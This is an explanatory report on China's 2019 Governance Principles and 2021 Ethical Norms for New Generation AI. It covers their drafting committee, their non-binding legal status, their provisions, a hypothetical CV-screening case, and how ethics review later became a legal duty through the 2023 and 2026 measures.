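# China's 2019 Governance Principles and 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence

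## Who wrote the two documents, and what legal standing do they have?

The Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Principles, 17 June 2019) and the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Norms, 25 September 2021) are two short Chinese texts on how people and organisations should develop, manage, sell and use AI. The Principles consist of eight paragraphs, one for each principle. The Norms have 25 articles in six chapters and give more detailed guidance for particular kinds of activity. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (the Expert Committee) issued both texts. It is a small group of academics and company executives linked to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Both texts are what lawyers call soft law, meaning that no agency can fine a company for breaching them and no court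 can enforce them as they stand.

### The 2017 Plan and the Expert Committee

Both documents go back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan is best known for its aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it also contains a timetable for rules. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, the State Council wanted an initial system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies by 2025, along with a framework for assessing security, and a comprehensive system by 2030. It also asked for more research on AI's legal, ethical and social aspects, and for codes of conduct for the people who design and develop AI products. The shared deadline for ethical norms and laws does not establish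 that the later ethics documents were a first stage of legislation, though it is easy to read them that way.

MOST held the kick-off meeting for the plan on 15 November 2017. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the meeting established a Promotion Office, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people, most of them senior scientists and engineers, to advise on major AI projects. The Expert Committee was formed later to work on governance. One member, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, sat on both committees.

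Sources differ slightly on who founded the Expert Committee. Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, say that MOST did. Huang was a member of the committee. According to the release note in the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Chinese text of the Principles, the Promotion Office founded it. The accounts are compatible because MOST leads that office.

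Sources disagree on the month the committee was created. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the Principles from a Washington think tank, gives March, citing Xue. February is the better date, because the Promotion Office held its 2019 work conference on 15 February, an obvious occasion to create a committee. The members may well have first met in March. This sequence is an inference from the dates, but it fits both accounts.

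New America lists seven members as of June 2019. Xue, the chair, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and a scholar of public policy. His college profile, *薛澜*, lists his fields as innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and on the philosophy and ethics of AI. Huang Tiejun of Peking University is a computer scientist, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law is a political scientist, and Li Renhan is a professor at Shanghai University. Zhou Bowen came from the e-commerce company JD.com, and Yin Qi from Megvii, which makes facial recognition software.

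*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), an early survey, describes the Committee as a group of university researchers, but it also included two executives whose companies had a direct interest in any rules that might follow. The Committee was weakest in law. Gao's university is the only obvious link to legal scholarship, and his own subject is politics. No member came from a ministry, a court or the legislature's staff. This was a reasonable group to write a statement of broad principles, though it would be a strange choice for a first draft of a statute.

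The Committee's membership seems not to have changed before it published the Norms. In mid-2021, about three months earlier, MERICS still counted seven members, including the executives from JD.com and Megvii. The Norms carry only the Committee's name, so they do not show who took part in the final drafting. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a speaker profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes Zeng as a member in April 2025. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from his research project, lists his membership as starting in 2019, with no end date. Xue's undated college profile lists him as chair. The Committee therefore appears to exist formally, but titles in biographies are weak evidence that it still meets or produces anything.

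### How the Committee drafted the texts

The Committee's main job in 2019 was to draft the Principles, which were published about four months after it was founded. Wang Zhigang, the minister of science and technology, announced in May that the work was under way. According to the release note, the Committee gathered suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and then consulted various parties. At the launch, Zhang Xu, a deputy director in MOST's strategic planning department, described the same steps and said that the principles had gained consensus, according to a report carried by Technology Times. Neither account includes the number of suggestions, the names of the parties or any change that the Committee made in response. One outside contributor, the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, is known by name; he reportedly sent written recommendations to the Committee's first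 meeting.

Other groups were writing similar texts in the same weeks. On 28 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by MOST and the city government, released the Beijing AI Principles. Three days later the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and invited comments until 30 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official". A think tank under a different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had led the alliance's creation in 2017, and the alliance's vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

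Some of the same people worked on these texts. MERICS credits Zeng with a leading role in drafting several of the main Chinese documents of the period, and he also ran the Beijing academy's centre for AI ethics. The industry pledge is a promise by its signatories. The Principles have no signatories, and the Committee addressed them to all parties involved in AI development, so a company could not opt in or out.

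The Committee released the Norms in 2021, two years after the Principles. China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), described the process in one sentence, listing a special study, concentrated drafting and consultation. The ministry added that the drafters had taken account of public concern about privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness. According to the preamble, the Norms were meant to carry out the 2017 Plan and develop the Principles in more detail. The preamble cites no statute as the basis for the Norms and mentions no future one.

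The Committee released the Norms at the 2021 Zhongguancun Forum, a Beijing event on science and innovation. Xue explained why in an interview on Schwarzman College's website. He said that new technologies always run into potential problems, and that small ones, if ignored, can build up until the whole of society opposes the technology and its development stalls. The forum would give the text its widest reach. He expected the Norms to give companies a fairly clear standard to work by and to be useful to government departments as well. He described innovation and governance as two wheels that together drive AI forward. His reasons suggest that he wants the industry to keep growing and thinks it needs public trust to do so. He did not present the Norms in this interview as preparation for a law.

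### Where they stand among Chinese legal texts

Officials and state media gave the Principles considerable weight. Li Meng, a vice-minister at MOST, told a Beijing conference in October 2019 that the founding of the Committee and the release of the Principles showed China's basic attitude towards responsible AI (Huanqiu, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿*, 2019). In the China Daily article *New principles in place for future AI growth*, Zhang (2019) called the Principles a framework for scientists and lawmakers. Xue told CGTN that the government "wrote these principles". In 2021 MERICS judged them the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. This is evidence of political backing, but a text's legal rank depends on who adopts it and by what procedure.

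China's Legislation Law sets out the main ranks of legal instruments, and the Administrative Penalty Law makes the power to punish depend on rank. Excluding the constitution and local legislation, the order is as follows.

| Type of text | Who makes it | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | All kinds, including detention |
| State Council regulation | The State Council | All kinds except those that restrict personal freedom |
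| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or similar agencies | Warnings, public criticism and limited fines |
| Policy document | The State Council, ministries and other official bodies | None |

A departmental rule is the lowest of the binding ranks here. A ministry must adopt it within its own powers, and the minister must sign an order to publish it. Without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, a ministry cannot use such a rule to reduce people's rights or add to their duties. Policy documents (plans, opinions, notices) rank below departmental rules and are not binding. They still matter a great deal in practice, because officials treat them as instructions from above and use them to allocate money and permits, but an agency cannot punish a company based on a policy document alone.

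The Principles and the Norms fall outside the three binding ranks. An expert committee has no power to make departmental rules, and no minister signed an order for either text. MOST posted the Norms on its website the day after their release, under a notice naming the Committee as the issuer. Accounts that say the ministry issued the Principles, as MERICS does at one point, make them sound slightly more official than they are. The 2017 Plan, from which both texts take their mandate, is also a policy document, so it could not make them binding. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance in several jurisdictions, also lists the Principles among China's non-binding guidelines, alongside voluntary technical standards and experts' proposals for an AI law.

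The Committee wrote the Norms in the form of a statute, which may leave readers unsure of their legal standing. They open with general provisions and a clause on scope, continue in numbered articles, some of which prohibit things outright, and end with a chapter on implementation. But they have no provision on enforcement and no punishment for violators, as CSET's translators noted in their introduction to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

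The last chapter, Articles 23 to 25, shows how the Committee meant the Norms to work without penalties. Under Article 23, the Committee interprets the Norms and guides their implementation. For a departmental rule, the ministry would normally do this, and its interpretation would carry official authority. The Committee cannot require companies or regulators to accept its interpretation.

Article 24 allows government departments at every level, companies, universities, research institutes, professional associations and other bodies to draw up their own more detailed ethical norms and measures, based on the Norms and according to their needs. The Chinese verb is 可 ("may"), so a company that writes no code of its own does not breach the Norms. The article gives departments no new legal powers, so a ministry that wanted to make part of the Norms binding would have to use its existing rule-making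 authority and follow the ordinary procedure.

Under Article 25, the Norms took effect on the day of publication, 25 September 2021, and the Committee is to revise them as the economy, society and AI develop. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* as "Active" and "Non-binding", and the text supports both labels. Listing the Norms as merely proposed would be a mistake, because they are a finished document that has been in effect since 2021, though only as soft law.

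## What do the Principles and the Norms ask for?

The Principles set broad aims for everyone involved in developing AI. The Norms repeat most of those aims and turn them into duties for people who govern, develop, supply or use AI. Neither text contains a numerical threshold, a deadline or a technical test, so the strength of each demand depends largely on its wording. A ban is much firmer than an instruction to "avoid" something or to improve "gradually".

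### The eight principles

Under the first of the Principles, harmony and friendliness, AI should increase the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values, and its development must not endanger the security of society. People should avoid misusing AI, and the Principles prohibit abuse and malicious use.

The principle of fairness and justice contains the most ambitious demand. In the English version by DigiChina, a translation project now at Stanford University, developers are to "eliminate bias and discrimination" at every stage from data collection to the finished application (DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019)). The version in the state newspaper China Daily, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adds "as much as possible", a qualification that is not in the Committee's Chinese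 text.

The principle of inclusivity and sharing is the broadest. Under it, AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions, help disadvantaged groups adapt, and reduce the digital divide. Developers should also avoid monopolies over data and platforms. Much of this is economic policy that a single company could do little to achieve.

The next two principles deal more with engineering and product design. Respect for privacy means people have a right to know and to choose. Organisations should set limits on how they collect, store, process and use personal information, and people should be able to revoke permission they have given. Security and controllability means making systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually making it possible to audit them and trace what they did. Developers should also make systems more robust and learn to assess their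 safety.

The principle of shared responsibility calls for an accountability mechanism that sets out the responsibilities of AI's developers, users and recipients. Whoever applies AI should tell people about its possible risks and effects. The principle of open collaboration encourages both exchange across disciplines and borders and an international framework for governing AI that respects each country's approach.

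The last principle, agile governance, means adjusting rules and management as the technology changes, and finding and resolving risks promptly while innovation continues. It ends with a call to keep studying and anticipating the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The text does not assign this research to anyone or describe the risks. The Beijing AI Principles, from the previous month, more explicitly encourage research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed it (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019)). Zeng Yi was their lead drafter, so the Expert Committee presumably knew of this more explicit wording when it chose "more advanced AI".

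### The six basic norms and the 18 specific ones

Article 3 of the Norms contains six basic norms for all AI activities:

- Improve human well-being, and put the public interest first.
- Promote fairness, share the benefits of AI widely, and offer alternatives to vulnerable groups where they need them.
- Protect privacy and data security.
- Keep AI controllable and trustworthy.
- Strengthen accountability, with humans bearing final responsibility.
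- Learn about AI ethics, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

Articles 5 to 22 then give specific norms for management, research and development, supply, and use. Article 2 defines management as strategic planning, making and applying policies, regulations and technical standards, allocating resources, and supervision. Most of that is the work of officials. Research and development includes product development, supply includes production, operation and sales, and use includes buying and consuming AI products as well as operating them.

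| Activity | Article | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5. Agile governance | Respect how AI develops; keep improving governance; do not chase quick results |
| | 6. Setting an example | Follow AI rules and policies; build ethics into management; respond to public concerns |
| | 7. Proper use of power | Define the limits of powers and the procedures for using them; respect privacy, freedom, dignity and safety |
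| | 8. Risk prevention | Monitor and assess risks; set up early warning |
| | 9. Inclusiveness and openness | Take account of everyone with a stake in AI; encourage exchange across fields and borders |
| Research and development | 10. Self-discipline | Review one's own work; do no research that violates ethics |
| | 11. Data quality | Follow data laws strictly; make data more complete, timely, consistent and accurate |
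| | 12. Safety and transparency | Make systems more explainable, reliable and controllable; gradually make them auditable, traceable and predictable |
| | 13. Bias and discrimination | Strengthen ethics review; avoid possible bias in data and algorithms |
| Supply | 14. Market rules | Do not disrupt competition through data or platform monopolies; respect intellectual property |
| | 15. Quality control | Monitor products; sell nothing that falls below quality standards |
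| | 16. Users' rights | Tell users that a product uses AI and what its limits are; give them a simple way to opt out |
| | 17. Emergencies | Prepare emergency and compensation plans; respond to feedback; be ready to help others intervene |
| Use | 18. Good use | Assess a product before using it; consider other people's lawful interests |
| | 19. Misuse | Understand a product's scope and harms; respect others' right not to use AI |
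| | 20. Malicious use | Do not use AI that breaks laws or ethical norms; do not use AI for illegal acts or to endanger national security or public safety |
| | 21. Feedback | Report security flaws, gaps in law and policy, and slow regulation |
| | 22. Skills | Learn to operate and maintain AI and to handle emergencies |

### What the Norms added and what they weakened

The largest addition is in Article 3(4), which gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to stop interacting with an AI system or suspend it at any time. The Principles had called for controllability, a property that engineers build into a system, whereas the Norms treat control as something people can exercise even if they had no part in building the system. The article gives all these rights to "humans" without specifying which people, so it does not settle whether a customer, an operator or a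 regulator may halt a system that thousands of other people are using.

Article 3(5) of the Norms makes humans ultimately responsible. A company following them could not blame its software for a harmful decision, though the article does not divide responsibility between the company that made the software and the one that bought it.

Article 7 of the Norms applies to people who hold power over AI, in practice mostly officials. It tells them to define the limits of their powers and prohibits them from infringing the lawful rights of people and organisations. The Principles contain nothing similar. The Norms also ask much more of users. The Principles ask users to be responsible and obey the law, while Articles 18 to 22 of the Norms ask them to assess products, acquire skills and report problems. Article 21 also asks them to report gaps in the law, which few consumers are equipped to do.

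The Chinese wording on rights also changed between the two documents. The Principles use 人类权益, which is closer to "the rights and interests of humankind", although both English versions translate it as "human rights". The Norms use 人权, the ordinary term for human rights. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023, went back to 人类权益.

Other demands became weaker. The Principles call for eliminating (消除) bias, while Article 13 of the Norms tells developers to "avoid" possible bias and "strive" for fairness. The new wording is easier to satisfy, though it is arguably more realistic, since no known method removes all bias from a system. Article 13 also adds a practical step by calling for ethics review. The Principles ask developers to avoid data and platform monopolies, but Article 14 forbids only using such monopolies to disrupt the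 market, so a company could hold one and still comply.

The Norms also omit some parts of the Principles. They mention sustainable development in general terms but drop the specific aims of saving resources, narrowing regional gaps and closing the digital divide. They omit the mechanism for revoking permission to use personal data. Suppliers must state a product's functions and limits, but the Norms do not repeat the instruction to tell people about possible risks and effects. The Norms also drop the call to study more advanced AI. Under Article 8, managers should research the potential risks of AI as it develops, which could include the risks of future systems, but the article does not mention those specifically.

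### Where the Norms repeat the law

Some of the Norms' provisions were already law. The NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body of China's legislature, passed the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August, about five weeks before the Norms came out.

Article 3(3) of the Norms says that people should handle personal information according to the principles of 合法、正当、必要和诚信 (lawfulness, propriety, necessity and good faith). The official Chinese text of Article 5 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same words in the same order. The match is hard to spot in English because DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) translates the last term as "sincerity", while CSET's translation of the Norms uses "good faith". On 17 August, three days before the law passed, a legislative committee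 was still recommending clearer wording on lawfulness, propriety and necessity. The Expert Committee therefore probably took the phrase from the finished law or a late draft, near the end of its work on the Norms.

Article 11 has a similar origin. It lists seven steps in handling data: collection, storage, use, processing, transmission, provision and disclosure. Article 3 of the Data Security Law lists the same seven in the same order, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). The personal information law adds deletion, so the Data Security Law is the more likely source. Article 11 also tells developers to obey the data laws strictly, which they were already required to do.

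A few similarities predate both laws. The Norms forbid stealing, tampering with or leaking personal information, which the Principles had already opposed in 2019. By the time the Norms came out, Articles 8 and 28 of the Data Security Law also required people who handle data to respect social morality and ethics. That duty is loose, and Article 45, which sets fines for neglecting data protection duties, does not cover either article.

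On data, the legislature acted first and the Committee followed. If the Norms were a first stage of legislation, one would expect the opposite order. Because the law was already in place, a company can break it by ignoring part of the Norms.

### "Human control" and *anquan*

Article 3(4) ends with an instruction to keep AI always under human control. CSET translates the Chinese phrase, 始终处于人类控制之下, literally. But AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy in a database of AI laws and policies, reads "under meaningful human control", although nothing in the Chinese phrase corresponds to "meaningful".

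The word "meaningful" has a history in the debate on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 coined "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to rule out control that exists only in name (Article 36 (2016)). Its *Human control and autonomous weapons* warned that without such a requirement, human legal judgement could become so diluted that it meant nothing. The phrase has no settled meaning, and Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments and others still have to define the concept together.

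AGORA took its translation from the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Zeng leads that centre, and it contributed to both the Principles and the Norms, according to slides by Yang. The extra word may therefore reflect what one of the drafters meant. But it is absent from the text that the Committee issued, and also from the later official English of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which used "AI always remains under human control" in its 2023 version of the Global AI Governance Initiative.

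The difference matters when a person approves every output of a system without examining it. That person's role would probably not meet a standard of meaningful control. The Chinese text sets no such standard, though the rights to refuse, leave and suspend in the same article give "control" some content. CSET translates the word for "suspend" as "terminate", but 中止 means to halt something that may later resume.

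Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls the instruction on human control the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI were entering Chinese policy debate. The wording supports this reading, since keeping control of powerful systems is a central concern in AI safety. But the rest of Article 3(4) is about accepting and leaving services, so the drafters were probably also thinking of ordinary consumers. The Principles had also raised the risks of more advanced AI in 2019, which is a better date for the first hint.

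The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, explains that in discussions of AI, safety can refer to human control over a system, while security can refer to cybersecurity or to keeping forbidden content offline. China Daily's English version of the fifth principle uses "safety", while DigiChina's uses "secure/safe".

The meaning of *anquan* is often clear from context. In Article 15 it means people's physical safety, and in Article 20 it means national security and safety at work. Its meaning is less clear in the preamble to the Principles, which says AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Senior leaders have used much the same phrase for years, and Sheehan thinks they were mostly concerned with national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. The fifth principle asks for robustness, explainability and resistance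 to interference, so there the word must at least include technical safety.

### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company builds an AI system that learns from past hiring decisions, scores each job applicant's CV and rejects the lowest-scoring half before a recruiter looks at the rest. The company is both developer and user, and it arguably also has the duties of a supplier because it operates the system.

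The first provision that applies is Article 13, under which the company should carry out an ethics review and look for bias in its data and algorithm. Past recruiters may have favoured men or graduates of certain universities, and the system could learn to do the same. The company must decide for itself which groups to compare, what counts as a fair result and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. It also chooses the reviewers, and Article 13 doesn't require it to abandon the system if they object. Ministries issued measures on ethics review only later, in 2023 and 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

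Under Article 12, the company should make the system more explainable and, gradually, easier to audit and trace. Recording each score and the reasons for it would be an obvious step. But the article sets no minimum standard, and it does not entitle a rejected applicant to see the reasons.

Article 16 looks clearer, but its word "users" (用户) may not cover job applicants. Under Article 16, the company should tell users that it uses AI, state what the system can and cannot do, and offer a simple way to opt out. The recruiter is plainly a user of the system, but an applicant neither buys it nor operates it. A company could therefore inform only its recruiters and claim to have complied. The wording allows that reading, though it is a poor way to read an ethical text, since applicants have the most to lose.

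Applicants have firmer support in Article 19, under which users of AI must respect the right of "relevant" parties not to use it. Together with the right of refusal in Article 3(4), this suggests that an applicant could ask for a person to read the CV instead. The company would have to respect that choice, but the Norms do not require it to give the application an equal chance or to read it by the same deadline. Article 3(2) goes slightly further for vulnerable groups, for whom the company should provide alternatives "as needed", though the company decides when they are needed.

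Article 3(5) clearly makes people at the company, not the system, accountable for the result. It leaves open which people are accountable and what they owe an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected.

The Personal Information Protection Law gives the same applicant more definite rights. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Losing a job opportunity would very likely count as a major influence. Article 55 also requires the company to assess the effects on personal information before it uses automated decision-making. The law appears more lenient than the Norms on consent. Article 13 lets a company handle personal information without consent where this is necessary to conclude a contract with the person. Under the Norms, the company should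 respect applicants' right to consent, and no exceptions are listed.

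## What effect have they had, and which demands are now binding?

Nobody has to obey the Principles or the Norms, an objection CSET's translators raised about the Norms. They could still have had an effect if companies followed them voluntarily, or if the state later wrote their demands into rules with sanctions. There is little evidence on whether companies did. The state has made one demand, ethics review, compulsory and has reused some of the documents' wording elsewhere.

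### What companies did

A year after the Principles came out, Xue Lan, the Expert Committee's chair, said in an interview that more AI companies had released internal management policies based on them (Dou 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). The interview includes no company names or figures, and Xue was judging his own committee's work. Even if more companies did release policies, it would be hard to separate the influence of the Principles from that of the Beijing AI Principles and the industry pledge.

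Xue was less satisfied with how companies behaved. He said they should collect less user data and protect the data they already had more strictly, in addition to any government legislation and regulation. Respect for privacy is one of the eight principles, so he was in effect admitting that a year of voluntary guidance had not been enough. The interview took place 15 months before the Committee released the Norms, so it is not evidence about them.

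A company's internal policy is weak evidence of how it behaves. A proper test of the Governance Principles' effect would compare how the same companies handled user data, or checked their systems for bias, before and after the Principles were issued in June 2019.

### How ethics review became a legal duty

Article 13 of the Norms tells developers to strengthen ethics review. Four official texts have since turned review into a duty with a procedure.

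| Text | Issuer and date | Legal rank | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Progress Law, revised | NPC Standing Committee, December 2021; in force from 1 January 2022 | Law | A duty to set up a mechanism for ethics review and to carry out reviews |
| Opinions on science and technology ethics (the 2022 Opinions) | General Offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, March 2022 | Policy document | An instruction to set up ethics committees in fields that include AI |
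| Trial Measures for ethics review (the 2023 Measures) | MOST and nine other bodies, September 2023; in force from 1 December 2023 | Policy document | A review procedure for all sciences, with a second review for seven kinds of project |
| Trial Measures for AI ethics review and services (the 2026 Measures) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies, March 2026 | Policy document | Review criteria specific to AI, and service centres that review projects for others |

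The duty to set up review mechanisms comes from the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), available in English from China Daily. Article 103 requires research institutions, universities, companies and public institutions to set them up according to the relevant state rules. Article 107 prohibits research, development and commercialisation that compromise scientific ethics, but does not specify whose ethical standards count. A regulator could use the Norms to decide what scientific ethics means for AI, but the article does not require this.

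MOST published a draft of the 2022 Opinions in July 2021, two months before the Committee issued the Norms, according to the translators' notes in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Article 13 therefore probably refers to an ethics review system that the ministry was already planning. The final Opinions also call for research between 2021 and 2025 on legislation covering the ethics of AI and other fields, and for turning important ethical norms into laws and regulations. This is strong evidence that the leadership wanted some ethical norms to become law, though the Opinions do not identify which ones.

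Formally, both sets of Measures are policy documents, because the ministries issued them by notice and a departmental rule needs an order signed by a minister. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news weekly Liaowang, nevertheless counts the 2026 Measures among departmental rules. China's Ministry of Science and Technology and its partners issued the 2023 set with the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body. Despite the Measures' formal status, a company would be unwise to ignore them, because Article 103 of the law makes review compulsory and leaves the details to state rules like these.

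### The 2026 procedure, step by step

Ten Chinese bodies, including MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology, issued the 2026 Measures on 20 March, with immediate effect. The public saw them about two weeks later. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a report from the European standards project SESEC, dates them to 2 April. The Measures apply to AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

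Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which requires an organisation working on AI to have a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas, a term the Measures leave undefined (CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025)). An organisation without a committee can send its projects to a service centre, which provincial authorities or ministries may set up. Secondary accounts tend to overstate who needs a committee. Geopolitechs says that every university, research institution and company that develops AI must set one up, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) describes the duty in similarly general terms.

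The project leader applies to the committee or centre. The application describes the algorithm, the sources of the data, the testing methods and the expected users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must meet to consider it, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They examine six areas:

- Human well-being: does the project have scientific or social value, and do its benefits justify its risks?
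- Fairness: did the developers choose training data sensibly and act to prevent bias?
- Controllability: does the system cope with extreme conditions, and can users intervene?
- Transparency: do the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and can they explain its results?
- Traceability: do logs record what happened at each stage?
- Privacy: do the developers protect private data well enough?

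*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Han Kun, describes the Measures as turning abstract ethical principles into procedural thresholds that organisations can apply and others can check. This describes the procedure fairly, but the criteria are still general. The Measures set no maximum error rate or acceptable gap between groups, so two committees could reasonably reach opposite decisions on the same system.

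The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve the project, refuse it or send it back for changes, and it can extend the deadline in complicated cases. Under the 2023 Measures, which fill gaps in the newer text, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present. A project sent back for changes must go through review again (修改后再审), although Geopolitechs translates the term as "approval after modification". The applicant has three working days to appeal, but only to the body that made the decision. If the grounds are sufficient, that body decides again within seven working days.

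Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In a public emergency, the whole review should normally take no more than 72 hours.

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
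- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

All three were already on the 2023 list. Provincial authorities organise the second review for most companies, while ministries organise it for central state-owned enterprises and institutions directly under central bodies. The experts check whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and report within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their report.

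Article 26 could exempt many projects from the second review. The exemption applies to projects that already need registration, filing or a permit under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided that the process covers ethics. MIIT's science and technology department describes this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Public chatbots could benefit, since their developers already have to disclose arrangements for explainability and human oversight when they file, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The Measures don't specify which filings are thorough enough to qualify.

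After approval, the committee reviews the project again at least once a year, or every six months if the project needed a second review. It can suspend or stop the work. Organisations must also register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report each year.

The Measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the Progress Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the two data laws. A company that skipped a review would most likely fall under Article 113 of the Progress Law, which covers breaches of management rules. Authorities can order the company to correct the breach and can issue a warning or public reprimand. The article provides for no fine, and its other sanctions, such as recovering grants and excluding offenders from publicly funded projects, matter only to organisations that take state money. Article 112 is harsher. It lets authorities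 confiscate illegal gains and, in serious cases, ban offenders from applying for related permits. But it applies to work that actually compromises ethics or endangers people or the state, which is harder to prove than a missing review. The direct penalty for skipping a review is therefore light for a private company without state funding.

Officials were still working out how to run the AI ethics review system in May 2026, when MIIT began a pilot programme in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)).

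### What changed from the 2025 draft

The ministries had published a draft in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text is stricter in several places. It makes privacy a separate review criterion and bars a service centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same project. The draft required committees only from organisations with the "necessary prerequisites", so a small company doing risky work might have avoided the requirement by saying it lacked the means. The final text drops that condition and names three more laws under which authorities can punish violations.

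In other changes, the ministries weakened the draft on two central demands of the Principles and the Norms, preventing misuse and making people answer for their systems. The draft would have required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as those of the intended use, but the final text mentions only the expected application. The draft also called for records detailed enough to identify who was responsible when something went wrong. The final version calls for records that make the whole process traceable, without mentioning the people responsible, and it removes "strengthening accountability" from the list of principles.

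### The job-screening system again

The company whose system scores CVs and rejects the lowest-scoring half would first have to decide whether the Measures apply. Unfair rejection on a large scale plausibly threatens human dignity, but the company makes the initial risk assessment itself. If it finds no such risk, whether sincerely or out of self-interest, it will not apply for a review. A company that bought a finished system would probably be outside the Measures, because they cover research and development. The Measures have no equivalent to the Norms' articles on users.

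If the company does apply, its committee would have to ask how the company chose the past hiring decisions used for training and what it did about bias. The fairness criterion expressly covers access to opportunities, which fits hiring well. The reviewers would also check the company's logs. Most importantly, they could refuse approval, which reviewers cannot do under the Norms.

The company still appoints the committee, although the 2023 Measures require some members from other organisations. A second review is unlikely because a hiring tool poses no obvious risk to safety or health and does not fit the other two categories.

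A rejected applicant has no role in this process. Only the project's side can appeal, and the Measures do not entitle applicants to see the committee's reasons. Applicants can report a suspected violation to the company or the authorities, but they would have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law to get an explanation of their rejection.

### The Cybersecurity Law and local rules

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 says the state will improve ethical norms for AI (完善人工智能伦理规范), support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives official work on AI ethics a basis in national law, but the article creates no ethical duty for companies and does not name the Norms. SESEC reads the amendment as a call for a more concrete mechanism, which the 2026 Measures then supply. The Measures themselves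 cite the Cybersecurity Law only as a source of penalties.

Local legislatures have gone into more detail. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. According to 瞭望, both sort AI applications by risk. High-risk applications must be assessed beforehand, while the rest need only prior disclosure and control afterwards. The laws thus turn the Principles' general aim of finding and resolving risks without stopping innovation into duties that vary with a product's risk.

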